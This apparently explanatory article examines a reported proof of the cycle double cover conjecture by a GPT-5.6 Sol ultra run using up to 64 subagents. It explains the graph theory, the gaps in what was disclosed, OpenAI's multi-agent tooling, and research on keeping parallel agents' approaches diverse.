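# How GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra used 64 parallel subagents to prove the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture

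## The conjecture and what OpenAI announced

The cycle double cover conjecture belongs to graph theory, the study of networks of points joined by lines. It concerns whether one can always pick a collection of closed loops in a network that runs along every line exactly twice. Mathematicians first published the conjecture in the 1970s and proved it for several kinds of network, but they did not find a general proof. On 10 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-5.6 Sol had produced one in just under an hour, using a setting called ultra and 64 subagents.

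An agent here is a language model that works in a loop and can use tools and take further steps before it answers. A subagent is an agent that another agent creates, with its own task and context. Running 64 subagents on one problem is a way to use more inference-time compute, which is the computing used while a trained model works on a problem, rather than to train it. It is hard to tell how much of the result is due to this extra compute. Any answer depends on what the problem was, how far people had got with it, and how much OpenAI disclosed about the run.

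### Graphs, cycles and bridges

A graph consists of vertices, drawn as dots, and edges, drawn as lines that each join two vertices. In a multigraph, two vertices may be joined by several edges, called parallel edges. OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*, the text it gave the model, restricts the problem to finite multigraphs without loops, which are edges that join a vertex to itself. Excluding loops does not weaken the result, because a loop is itself a cycle and can be used twice.

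A cycle is a route along edges that returns to its starting vertex and visits no other vertex more than once. More precisely, it is a connected piece of the graph in which every vertex meets exactly two of the piece's edges. Two parallel edges therefore form a cycle of length two, but a single edge walked out and back does not. If it did, the conjecture would be trivial, because going out and back along each edge would cover every edge of any graph exactly twice.

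A cycle double cover of a graph is a list of cycles, repeats allowed, in which every edge of the graph occurs exactly twice. For example, the corners and edges of a cube form a graph with 8 vertices and 12 edges, and the boundary of each of the cube's six faces is a cycle of four edges. Every edge lies on exactly two faces, so the six boundaries form a cycle double cover.

Some graphs have a double cover only if the same cycle can be used twice. Carmesin's *The cycle double cover theorem* gives the example of a bowtie, two triangles that share a single vertex. The triangles are its only cycles, so the only double cover uses each of them twice.

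Other graphs have no cover at all, and the reason is always a bridge, an edge whose removal increases the number of separate pieces of the graph. If an edge between vertices u and v lies on a cycle, the rest of the cycle still connects u and v after the edge is removed, so the edge is not a bridge. A bridge therefore lies on no cycle, and no list of cycles can cover it even once. For example, the bowtie loses its double cover if its two triangles are pulled apart and joined by a new edge, because that edge is a bridge.

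The conjecture is that bridges are the only obstacle:

> Every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover.

In a bridgeless graph every edge lies on at least one cycle, so it is easy to cover each edge at least once. Covering each edge exactly twice is harder, because a cycle chosen to cover one edge also passes through others that may already be covered twice, and fixing the count in one part of the graph can make it wrong in another.

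Carmesin also describes the problem geometrically. Given a cycle double cover, we can glue the rim of a disc to each cycle in the list. Every edge then borders exactly two discs, so the discs form a surface, except that it may pinch together at single points. For the cube, this rebuilds the cube's surface. For the bowtie, it gives two spheres that touch at one point. Under a stronger conjecture, every graph that stays connected when any single vertex is removed has a cycle double cover that gives a surface with no pinching. According to Oum's exposition of the new proof, *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026), the new theorem settles this stronger conjecture for cubic graphs, in which exactly three edges meet at every vertex, but it remains open in general.

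### Who posed it, and when

OpenAI's short paper, *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture*, credits the conjecture to W. T. Tutte, George Szekeres (1973), Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh (1978), and Paul Seymour (1979). Seymour stated it for all bridgeless graphs and Szekeres for bridgeless cubic graphs, while Itai and Rodeh had an equivalent version, as Oum notes. Graph theorists have long known how to deduce the general statement from the cubic one.

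Tutte's place on the list is odd because he does not claim authorship of the conjecture in the letter OpenAI cites. He wrote it privately on 22 July 1987 to the graph theorist Herbert Fleischner, who had asked where the conjecture came from. *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) prints the whole letter, which Fleischner had shared as a photocopy. Tutte wrote that he too had failed to find an original reference, and he thought the conjecture "well established in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it". The closest he remembered coming to it in print was a 1948 paper on drawing graphs on surfaces, which showed that certain cubic graphs have such covers.

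Zhang concludes from this that the problem has been open for at least 80 years, and that the press reports are wrong to call it 50 years old. The evidence doesn't quite support the 80-year figure. Tutte's letter doesn't date the conjecture, and his paper is 78 years old and, by his own recollection, doesn't mention it. To reach 80, one has to assume that people were already discussing the general question when Tutte wrote the paper. That is plausible, because someone who proves that particular graphs have double covers will probably wonder about the rest, but the paper was about surfaces, which gave Tutte a reason to prove those results anyway. It is safer to say that the conjecture reached print 50 years ago, after circulating by word of mouth for an unknown but probably long time.

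### What mathematicians had proved before 2026

OpenAI lists three partial results, and each of them marks off a region where a counterexample could not hide.

A planar graph is one that can be drawn on a sheet of paper with no edges crossing. The method used for the cube works for planar graphs in general, because the drawing divides the paper into regions, counting the outside as one, and every edge has a region on either side. However, if parts of the graph are joined only at a single vertex, as in the bowtie, the boundary of a region may pass through that vertex twice and so fail to be a cycle. In a 1985 survey, François Jaeger avoids this problem by treating the parts that meet at such vertices separately.

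The second case is cubic graphs whose edges can be coloured red, blue and green so that the three edges at every vertex have different colours. The red and blue edges together form a set of separate cycles, because every vertex meets exactly one edge of each colour. The same is true of the red and green edges, and of the blue and green edges. Each colour belongs to two of these three pairs, so every edge is covered exactly twice. OpenAI credits this observation to Szekeres in 1973, but the letter that Zhang prints suggests that Tutte made it earlier, since he recalled finding double covers for these same graphs in 1948.

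The last and deepest of the three results involves the Petersen graph, a cubic graph with 10 vertices and 15 edges that is a standard source of counterexamples in graph theory. Its edges have no three-colouring of the kind just described. It still satisfies the conjecture, because six of its five-edge cycles cover each edge exactly twice, but it is the smallest case in which the colouring argument does not work. Placing extra vertices along its edges gives a subdivision of the Petersen graph. In 1994, Brian Alspach, Luis Goddyn and Cun-Quan Zhang (the same Zhang who published Tutte's letter) proved that every bridgeless graph containing no such subdivision has a cycle double cover. Alspach and Zhang had announced the cubic case in 1986.

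Jaeger had observed that a smallest counterexample, if there was one, would have to be a snark, a type of cubic graph whose edges cannot be three-coloured. By the 1994 theorem, it would also have to contain a Petersen subdivision. Nobody had a method that worked for all the remaining graphs. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton University, said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the conjecture was well known and had "received a considerable amount of attention over the years".

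### The announcement

OpenAI made three GPT-5.6 models generally available on 9 July 2026, of which Sol was the most capable. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), introduced ultra as the highest-capability setting. By default, ultra runs four agents in parallel and uses more tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes, to get stronger results sooner. The page also showed results with 16 agents on two benchmarks. The conjecture run used 64, far more than the four a customer gets by default.

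Ethan Knight, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the result the next day in a post on X. King of Computer Media's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Solves 50-Year Graph Theory Problem* (2026) reproduces the post. Knight wrote that the model had produced a proof "using 64 subagents in just under one hour", and he shared the prompt and the proof. Every later account takes both numbers from that sentence. Knight didn't specify whether 64 was the total number of subagents or the most that worked at once. The prompt allowed "up to 64 concurrent agents", so the run could have used fewer than 64 in total, or more if new agents replaced those that had finished.

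The proof is three pages long, including references, and it is correct. Carmesin says so without qualification, and several people have since written the proof out in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In a short statement of AI use on the first page, OpenAI describes the proof as "entirely due to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra" and attributes the write-up to "Codex (with GPT 5.6 Sol)". Codex is the company's agent software for programming and similar work. The run with the subagents produced the mathematics, but a second process wrote it up. This matters when using the paper as evidence about the run, because the order of the argument, the remarks on earlier work and the choice of references may all date from the write-up.

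### What is public and what is not

In the table below, the root agent is the agent that receives the prompt, creates and directs the others, and gives the final answer.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Public since 10 July; OpenAI describes it as the full prompt |
| The proof | Public since 10 July, in the version written up with Codex |
| A Lean version of the proof from OpenAI | Public since July |
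| Number of subagents and time taken | One sentence in Knight's post |
| The root agent's answer before the write-up | Not public |
| A transcript of the run, or any record of what each subagent did | Not public |
| Tokens used, or their cost | Not public |
| Earlier attempts on the conjecture, with this prompt or another | Not public |

OpenAI has not filled these gaps since July, although it has shown that it can release more. On 1 August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. It gave the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions, roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices, and released the model's narration of its thinking with each solution. A narration is weaker evidence than a log, because it can be tidier than what actually happened, but it would still be useful. OpenAI has released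 neither a narration nor a cost for the cycle double cover run.

The missing transcript limits what anyone can claim about how the agents worked together. The prompt contains detailed instructions for dividing the search and checking candidate proofs, but these show only what OpenAI asked the agents to do. The published record is equally consistent with the subagents following the instructions closely and with one subagent finding the right idea early while the rest contributed nothing.

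The number of earlier attempts may be the most important missing detail. If OpenAI ran this prompt once and got a proof within the hour, the method looks very strong. But if the same prompt failed fifty times first, or if the company tried a few hundred other famous conjectures that week and only this one was solved, the hour covers only the successful run and leaves out the effort spent on the others. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* quotes Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, who said within days that AI companies were "attacking many open problems at once" and "only reporting the successes, of course". Bloom was writing about the industry and had no inside knowledge of this run. But the prompt gives some reason to think his remark applies here, because one of its rules forbids searching the web for a solution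 to "this exact conjecture or benchmark". That wording seems more likely to come from a template already used on other problems than from a prompt written for a single famous one.

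## The root agent, its subagents and how they communicate

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the agents did during the run, but the company has documented the kind of software they used, so we can work out what they could do. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers who use its models in their own programs through an application programming interface (API).

A developer sends a single request with the multi-agent option switched on. The model that receives it becomes the root agent and may create subagents, which may create subagents of their own. The agents form a tree, and each agent's address gives its place in the tree. The root's address is `/root`. If the root creates a subagent named `reviewer`, its address is `/root/reviewer`, and if the reviewer creates a subagent named `tester`, that agent's address is `/root/reviewer/tester`.

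Every agent in the tree runs the same model and has access to the same tools. The root also combines the subagents' results. If the cycle double cover run worked this way, its subagents were copies of Sol that differed only in their instructions and the text they had built up while working.

### Separate contexts

A model's context is the text it can read as it writes: its instructions, its earlier output and whatever its tools have returned. Each subagent has its own context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, an introduction to the same idea in Codex, explains that this helps because a model becomes less reliable as its context fills with notes, logs and other clutter, a problem known as context rot. A subagent keeps the clutter in its own context and returns a summary.

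In a search for a proof, the clutter in an agent's context is mostly failed attempts. If an agent spends twenty pages on an induction that doesn't work, those pages stay in its context and influence what it writes next. A new subagent can start without them. But the root depends on the subagents' summaries, and if a subagent leaves a promising partial idea out of its report, the other agents may never learn of it.

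A setting in Codex lets an agent pass a new subagent none of its history, the last few turns or all of it, according to Shi's *Codex Source Dive (III)*, a reading of the program's source code. (A turn runs from an incoming message to the agent's reply.) A walkthrough on CSDN, a Chinese site for developers, gives "all" as the default. The conjecture prompt tells the root not to reveal the currently favoured approach to most agents. A subagent that starts with the root's whole history may already have read about that approach, so the root would need to override the default to follow the instruction properly.

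### The six actions

The agents coordinate through six actions. OpenAI's servers carry them out, so the developer doesn't have to write any code for them.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a subagent and gives it its first task |
| `send_message` | Leaves a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn |
| `followup_task` | Gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes its turn |
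| `wait_agent` | Makes the agent that calls it wait for an update in its own mailbox |
| `interrupt_agent` | Stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context |
| `list_agents` | Returns the tree, with each agent's status and latest task |

As an invented example, suppose the root has an idea for covering a graph with sets of edges, where every edge is in exactly two of the sets and each set has an even number of edges at every vertex. This gives a cycle double cover if every such set can be split into cycles with no edges left over. The root calls `spawn_agent` with the name `even_sets` and asks for a proof of this lemma. The new agent, `/root/even_sets`, starts work, and the root can carry on with something else.

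A little later, the root uses `send_message` to tell the subagent that the graph may be disconnected, a detail it had left out earlier. The message goes into the subagent's mailbox. The root has nothing else to do, so it calls `wait_agent`.

The subagent finds a proof. It considers a walk that starts at any vertex the set touches and follows the set's edges without using any edge twice. The set has an even number of edges at each vertex, so whenever the walk reaches a new vertex, there is an unused edge to leave by. The walk eventually returns to a vertex it has already visited, and the stretch between the two visits is a cycle. Removing that cycle leaves a set that still has an even number of edges at every vertex, so the same argument applies until no edges are left.

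This answer arrives in the root's mailbox and ends its wait. The root notices that the proof doesn't mention parallel edges, where the walk can go out along one edge and straight back along the other. The root sends a `followup_task` to the same address. The subagent still has its proof in context, so it only needs to add that two parallel edges count as a cycle of length two.

If another subagent had meanwhile shown that the covering sets could not be built, the root could have stopped this one with `interrupt_agent` and given it a different task later. The root would also need `list_agents` to keep track of dozens of requests like this.

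According to CSDN's walkthrough, a new agent can write to other running agents as well as to its parent, so messages don't have to go through the root. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, quotes a description of ultra's subagents as "trained to cooperate and allowed to communicate with each other during a task".

### What "multiagent v2" refers to

The prompt includes the instruction "Use multiagent v2 aggressively and dynamically". The name "multiagent v2" comes from Codex and doesn't appear in the API guide, where the version label is v1. *Commit Graph*, a copy of Codex's public change log, shows that in April 2026 a developer with the handle jif-oai added settings to a Codex feature named `multi_agent_v2`.

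After GPT-5.6 came out, a user in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, found that Codex's list of models assigned Sol and the mid-sized Terra to version 2 and the smallest model, Luna, to version 1. Sol kept using version 2 even after the user turned the feature off. The user also noted that Sol and Terra support ultra but Luna does not, and suspected that ultra depends on version 2, but couldn't confirm it. The conjecture prompt is some evidence for the connection, because OpenAI gave it to Sol in the ultra setting and it refers to version 2 by name.

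The API guide seems to describe the main features of version 2 well. Shi found the same six actions in Codex, along with mailboxes and addresses that begin with `/root`, and OpenAI calls the API feature "similar to ultra mode in Codex".

The details are less certain because version 2 changed during the spring. *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide from April, lists a `close_agent` action that the API doesn't have. In the guide, `followup_task` queues work without immediately starting a turn, whereas in the API it starts one. OpenAI also hasn't specified which program ran the prompt. Codex or an internal version of it is the most likely candidate, given the prompt's wording and OpenAI's use of Codex for the write-up.

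Running the prompt in Codex and reading the logs would only partly make up for the missing transcript. Since early June, Codex has encrypted the instructions that a main agent passes to its subagents (The Decoder, *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*). *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the encryption covers the text of `spawn_agent`, `send_message` and `followup_task`, and that only OpenAI's servers hold the key. The subagents' output is still readable, so an outsider could see what each subagent produced but not the root's instructions to it, which would show how the root divided the problem. OpenAI has given no reason for the change. Many developers suspect that it wants to stop competitors from training their models on these instructions.

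### How many agents at once, and how many in total

In the API, developers can cap how many subagents are active at once. The cap covers the whole tree, including subagents of subagents, but excludes the root. It defaults to 3 and can be set as high as the developer likes. There is no fixed limit on the total number of subagents a run creates or on the depth of the tree.

The prompt's limit of 64 concurrent agents therefore allows very different total numbers of subagents. If 64 subagents each work for ten minutes and the root replaces each one as soon as it finishes, the run uses 384 subagents in an hour. But the root could also decide that five are enough.

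Codex counts agents slightly differently from the API. As of April, its cap included the root and was 4 by default, which left room for three subagents. When the developer who introduced the cap set it to 3 and asked for four subagents, Codex created two and reported that it had reached the limit. Codex also counted every open subagent, while the API counts only active ones, so an idle subagent could take up a place in Codex but not in the API.

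Both defaults give a root with three subagents. Ultra's default of four agents in parallel is probably the same arrangement, although OpenAI doesn't specify whether the four include the root. If the prompt's 64 agents included the root, there could be at most 63 subagents at once, one fewer than the 64 in Ethan Knight's announcement. The difference doesn't matter in practice, but Knight may have been repeating the cap from the prompt instead of reporting a count from the run.

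In November 2026 OpenAI still advised developers to keep the default of 3 subagents for most tasks. By then the feature also worked with GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. The Agents API, a newer OpenAI product, has a default of 6 subagents, according to its *Multi-agent* page.

Before GPT-5.6, Codex created subagents only if the user explicitly asked. In ultra, according to Vaughan, the model decides to create them as part of its own strategy. The conjecture prompt asks for subagents, so Codex would have created them under either rule.

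### How this differs from voting and from a fixed pipeline

One simpler way to use many copies of a model on the same problem is independent sampling. A program gives the model the same question many times, without letting the copies see each other's work, and takes the most common answer. This works well when the answer is a number, but it is less useful for a proof, because a hundred attempts will probably produce a hundred different texts, and someone still has to work out which of them, if any, is correct.

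A root agent can use the first round of attempts to guide the second. It can pass one subagent's lemma to another, ask a subagent to fill a gap, or move agents away from an idea that has failed. But it doesn't have to do any of this. If the root gives 64 subagents the same task, shares none of its history with them and only reads their finished answers, the result is independent sampling with the root as judge. The software allows this, and nothing OpenAI has published rules out the possibility that the successful run worked in nearly this way.

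Another alternative is a fixed pipeline, in which a programmer decides beforehand how many agents there will be, what each will do and in what order. For example, ten agents might propose proofs, five check them for errors and one write up any proofs that pass. With OpenAI's software, the root makes these decisions during the run, and the company advises against the multi-agent feature for developers who need a "fixed, deterministic execution graph". The conjecture prompt also forbids the root from assigning a set number of agents to each strategy. Reading the prompt therefore tells us much less about what happened than reading a pipeline's code would, and running it again could produce a very different tree of agents.

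### When one agent is better

OpenAI recommends a single agent for short tasks, tasks where each step depends directly on the one before, and tasks where several agents would compete to change the same thing. It warns that subagents can use more tokens and may not help much with "a single ordered chain of reasoning", or when one slow outside operation takes up most of the time. In Codex, it suggests parallel agents mainly for jobs that involve a lot of reading, because agents that edit code at the same time can create conflicts.

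The search for a proof can be split among several agents, even though a finished proof is an ordered chain of reasoning, which by this advice is a job for one agent. Nobody knew in advance which method would settle the cycle double cover conjecture, and agents can try several methods at once without waiting for each other. OpenAI's list of suitable tasks includes "Exploring separate approaches to a problem concurrently". Different agents can also check different lemmas.

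Following one approach from the first idea to the last step is much harder to split among agents. If one agent needs forty minutes to do it, 64 agents will also need forty minutes, unless the approach breaks into lemmas that they can prove in parallel. Without such lemmas, the extra agents help mainly by making it more likely that one of them starts with the right idea. The published proof is short enough to fit easily in one subagent's context.

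## Dividing the search among independent agents

Much of the conjecture prompt is about keeping the agents from all trying the same thing. OpenAI told the root agent to start with varied approaches, hide the leading one from most subagents, track which ideas the subagents are using, and move them away from ideas that have become crowded or stuck. No published record shows whether the root agent followed these instructions. We can still work out what each one is for, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 on parallel agents give some idea of which ones are good advice.

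### What independence is worth

Suppose a single attempt at a proof succeeds with probability 0.02. If 64 agents make independent attempts, they all fail with probability 0.98^64, or about 0.27, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.73.

Now suppose the 64 attempts split evenly into four approach families, the prompt's term for attempts that rest on the same mathematical idea, and that the members of a family always succeed or fail together. There are then effectively four attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 0.08. The expected number of successful agents is 1.28 in both cases, but in the second case successes come in groups of 16, and 15 of each group are redundant.

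Real attempts probably lie in between. Two agents with the same idea may both fail because the idea can't work, or one may find a trick that the other misses. We can model this by splitting the 0.02 into the chance that an idea can work and the chance that an agent with a workable idea completes the proof. The table gives the chance of at least one success for two such splits.

| How the 64 agents are grouped | Ideas rarely work (0.1) but are easier to carry out (0.2) | Ideas often work (0.5) but are hard to carry out (0.04) |
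|---|---|---|
| 64 families of 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 families of 4 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 4 families of 16 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 1 family of 64 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Diversity matters much more when the hard part is finding the right idea than when it is making the idea work. It isn't clear which was the hard part for the cycle double cover conjecture. Thomas Bloom's guess about why people missed the proof, which The Decoder quotes, suggests it was making the idea work. He imagines a mathematician trying the natural version of the argument, seeing it fail and giving up, while an AI keeps trying small variations. If he is right, it was worth having several agents work on the same idea.

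These probabilities are invented, and the model is simplified. It treats every idea as equally promising. If one idea has a 0.1 chance of success and 64 alternatives have a 0.001 chance each, putting every agent on the most promising idea is better (0.10 against 0.06), even if they all succeed or fail together. The model also leaves out how agents affect one another, both when one finishes what another started and when a mistake spreads. And it has only one round, whereas the root can reassign agents once it sees what has failed.

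*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a more formal model, comparing many parallel attempts with one agent that thinks for as long as all of them combined. Each method has a minimum failure rate that extra compute can't reduce. Parallel attempts have one because they sometimes all fail for the same reason. With enough attempts, the parallel method does better if its minimum is lower than the single agent's. In the plotted examples, the parallel method does better when the correlation between attempts is 0 or 0.2, and the single agent does better when it is 0.5 or 0.8. These thresholds don't carry over to a proof search, which needs only one success, because the attempts in the model vote on an answer. But 64 agents that think alike may still be a worse use of compute than one agent that thinks for longer.

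### The opening portfolio

The root's first instruction for managing the search is to begin with "a genuinely diverse portfolio of approaches". The prompt lists eleven kinds, and they would lead agents to do quite different work. Here are four of them, as they might apply to this conjecture:

- For a structural induction, an agent shrinks the graph by an edge or two, assumes that the smaller graph has a double cover, and tries to repair the cover when the missing edges go back in.
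- For a flow formulation, it labels the edges with nonzero elements of a group so that the labels balance at every vertex, then tries to read a cover off the labels. The published proof takes this route.
- For a transition system, it decides how the cycles pass from edge to edge. In a cubic graph, it's easy to produce closed walks that use every edge twice in total. The hard part is stopping a single walk from using the same edge twice.
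- For an embedding, it draws the graph on a surface and uses the boundaries of the faces.

The root needs this instruction because copies of one model don't vary their approaches much on their own. A commentary on a study by Anthropic, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, reports that individual agents generally took the same actions in the same situations, so if one made a bad move, the rest did too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how language models respond to open-ended requests, lists several suspected causes of similar responses from earlier research, including training on synthetic data and training to align models with human preferences. If the cause lies in the models, adding agents won't help much, a possibility the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also raises.

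*Athanor* (2026) describes an example from a research project in which four agents spent several days improving a language model by further training. They had 447 datasets to choose from, looked at 43 and used 27. One dataset made up 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture, although no agent had run a controlled comparison of it with another source. At hour 36, one agent noticed that all of the team's models depended on this dataset and trained a new line of models on other data. These scored worse, as did a second alternative, and by the fourth day all four agents were refining the same model. The agents tried too few alternatives, too late, to establish whether they had found the best dataset early.

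Increasing reasoning effort can make agents even more alike. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 40 agents looked for a hidden configuration of aircraft collision-avoidance software. As the reasoning effort of the model, GPT-6 Luna, increased, the average number of distinct hypotheses that the agents tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3, out of 46. In a physics task it fell from 14.2 to 8.8, out of 16. Each agent was at least as likely as before to solve the problem, but they all favored the same informative tests. This is a concern for ultra, which runs many copies of a strong reasoning model.

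More diversity isn't always better, though. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a system of agents that discuss research ideas, and its best results came from groups of eight with 50% diversity rather than the maximum. The conjecture prompt specifies "substantially different" approaches but sets no target for diversity, so the root has to judge how different they should be.

Assigning a set number of agents to each strategy was probably banned because nobody knows at the start which strategies deserve the most effort. With a fixed quota, sixteen agents might keep working on embeddings after one of them had shown that the approach couldn't succeed.

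Some evidence supports firmer assignments. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports a programming experiment in which four agents could read each other's attempts and notes, and nobody told them what to do next. Within 13 minutes, two of the agents had duplicated each other's work on two features. The second duplication happened even though one agent had announced its plan, because the other would have had to reread the right note to see it. The paper's system therefore uses an advisor agent to assign explicit tasks. The conjecture prompt doesn't rule this out, because the root can give every subagent a precise task and still change the numbers from round to round. The wording would be a problem only if the root took "dynamically" to mean that subagents should choose their own tasks.

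### Hiding the favoured approach

The prompt instructs the root agent to hide the favoured approach from most agents, because otherwise they may all converge on "the same attractive but incomplete reduction". The Decoder reports that most of the 64 agents were "deliberately kept in the dark", but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that. The root agent may not have followed the rule, or may have revealed the favoured approach by passing its own history to the other agents.

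*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) supports the rule, at least for the early rounds. In the study, groups of agents discussed a topic and wrote a research proposal together, producing over 10,000 proposals on 20 topics. The study measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the four extra agents raised the total only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

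In the same study, groups with a senior leader produced proposals that clustered much more tightly around a common average than those from groups of junior equals. Groups with no assigned roles clustered about as tightly as the leader-led ones, so the leader can't be the whole explanation, and the result doesn't clearly count against having a root agent. A technique from human group work, in which members write down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, helped at the start. The prompt's rule does much the same thing. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to mathematical problem solving, where the agents have to get the right answer and variety is useful only as a way to find it.

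*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) provides the best evidence against early independence. It compared teams of identical agents that shared a message log to the same number of agents working alone. In one test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 played ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games that come without instructions. Teams of three won 4.6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five won 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. It would take about 13 independent agents to match the team of three, and 33 to match the team of five. In one game, 64 solo attempts all failed, while teams of five won 65% of the time.

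In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol agents tried to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best team of four got down to 1,957 bytes after 96 hours, against 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best human solution. The team did this by converging. When one agent found a good design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes and began improving different parts of it. Under the conjecture prompt's rule, most of the agents wouldn't have known about the design so early.

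However, there are three reasons to doubt that the same would hold for the conjecture. First, agents in the games and the compression task could measure their progress, so they knew which discoveries were worth copying. A half-finished proof has no score, and an elegant reduction can look like progress when it isn't. On a set of computer tasks without reliable feedback, Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Second, communication took time to help. In the compression task, the team was behind for about the first hour, which is longer than the whole conjecture run. Third, the instructions limited how much their teams could converge. Each agent had to start with a distinct approach, could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and had to keep at least one meaningful variation of its own.

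Both sets of instructions have agents start from different points and share later, so they differ mostly in timing. Park and colleagues let agents share as soon as one has a measurably better result. Under the conjecture prompt, agents wait until they have developed their ideas far enough to show their strengths and gaps. Waiting seems sensible for a problem with no score, though nobody has tested it on a proof of this kind.

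### The registry of approach families

OpenAI told the root agent to keep a registry of approach families and to group agents "by the mathematical idea they are using, not by superficial wording". This can be difficult because mathematicians often describe the same idea in several ways.

Oum gives a result by François Jaeger that shows how this could happen here. Suppose three agents are working on cubic graphs. Alice is trying to colour the edges with three colours so that the colours differ at every vertex. Bob is trying to cover every edge exactly twice with three sets of edges, each with an even number of edges at every vertex. Carol is trying to do the same with four sets. Jaeger showed that a graph allows all three or none, so the agents' tasks are equivalent even though their approaches look different.

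Bob's sets become Alice's colouring if each edge gets the colour of the one set that leaves it out. At a vertex, each set contains either zero or two of the three edges. The three edges occur six times in total, so every set must contain exactly two of them. Each set therefore leaves out only one edge at the vertex, so the three edges get different colours. Carol's four sets become three if her first set is combined with each of the others in turn, keeping the edges that lie in exactly one of the two. Every edge still lies in exactly two sets.

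All three agents will therefore fail on the Petersen graph, which has no such colouring. A registry that went by wording would list three families, but a good one would list a single family with a known counterexample. (The published proof avoids this obstacle by using up to eight sets.)

When many agents end up in one family, the prompt instructs the root to move some of them to neglected families. The root must then choose between putting an agent on an idea that is going well and putting it on one that nobody has tried properly. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) studies a small version of this problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two others without knowing their success rates. It uses an explicit algorithm to push the agent to explore. The conjecture prompt contains only the instruction, without an algorithm, so this choice depends on the root's judgement.

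Without some pressure of this kind, agents tend to converge on similar choices. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses about 10,000 machine-learning experiments by two agents that shared a leaderboard. A measure of how much their choices of experiment differed jumped to 0.48 when the second agent joined, then fell to about 0.13 as both settled on the winning component. Their prompts explicitly allowed for diversity, which periodically sent them back to exploring but didn't stop the overall convergence. The figures are rough because 78% of the experiments had no reliable record of which agent ran them.

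*SwarmResearch* (2026) gives the coordinator less power. Its coordinator also has to maintain a varied population of ideas, but it can only choose which earlier work a search agent starts from and add a little context. It may not tell the agent which idea to pursue, which protects the agents from a coordinator with poor judgment about ideas. The conjecture prompt gives the root more control, so the root can correct overcrowding directly, but a mistake in the registry could misdirect dozens of agents.

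### Blocked routes and the missing lemma

A lemma is a statement proved on the way to a larger result, and it is usually easier to prove than that result. Sometimes an argument works until it needs a lemma that would be a major theorem in its own right, perhaps as hard as the original problem. The prompt's term for this is a "theorem-strength missing lemma". When a route gets stuck at one, the root should mark the route as blocked and assign more agents to it only if someone proposes a materially new way forward.

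The Strong Embedding Conjecture, the stronger conjecture about surfaces with no pinching, shows why. Under this conjecture, every graph that stays connected after losing any single vertex can be drawn on some surface without crossings so that a cycle bounds every face.

An agent that assumes this conjecture can derive the cycle double cover conjecture from it. The agent splits the bridgeless graph into parts that meet only at single vertices, then draws each part on a surface so that every face is bounded by a cycle. Each edge lies between two different faces, because a cycle runs along each of its edges only once. The face boundaries therefore cover every edge exactly twice, and the agent can report that it has only one lemma left to prove, which is the conjecture it assumed.

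But that lemma is the Strong Embedding Conjecture, which is still open in general and is at least as hard as the problem the agent started with. Considering only cubic graphs doesn't help either, because the two conjectures are equivalent for connected bridgeless cubic graphs. Gluing discs to the cycles of a double cover never causes a pinch at a vertex with three edges, so the agent would only have restated its question in terms of surfaces.

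An agent can write a short, correct and elegant argument that still depends on an unproved lemma. This is why the prompt warns the root agent not to let an approach dominate "merely because it gives elegant reductions". If the root judged approaches by how few steps were missing, this one would look nearly finished, and the root might send another twenty agents to prove the lemma.

Reducing the problem to an equivalent one can still be useful. The proof in Oum's exposition starts by showing that it is enough to consider cubic graphs that stay connected after losing any two edges. This version is equivalent to the conjecture, but it gives the next step more to work with because every vertex has exactly three edges and the graph is well connected. So besides checking whether the missing lemma implies the conjecture, the root has to judge whether the new version is easier to attack, and the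 prompt doesn't explain how to judge that.

The rule could make the root give up on an approach too early. If Bloom is right that the key was a small twist on a natural attempt that fails, a strict root might have blocked the successful approach after the first failure and rejected the twist because it didn't look "materially new". A lenient root could accept every small change as a new mechanism, and the rule would then have no effect.

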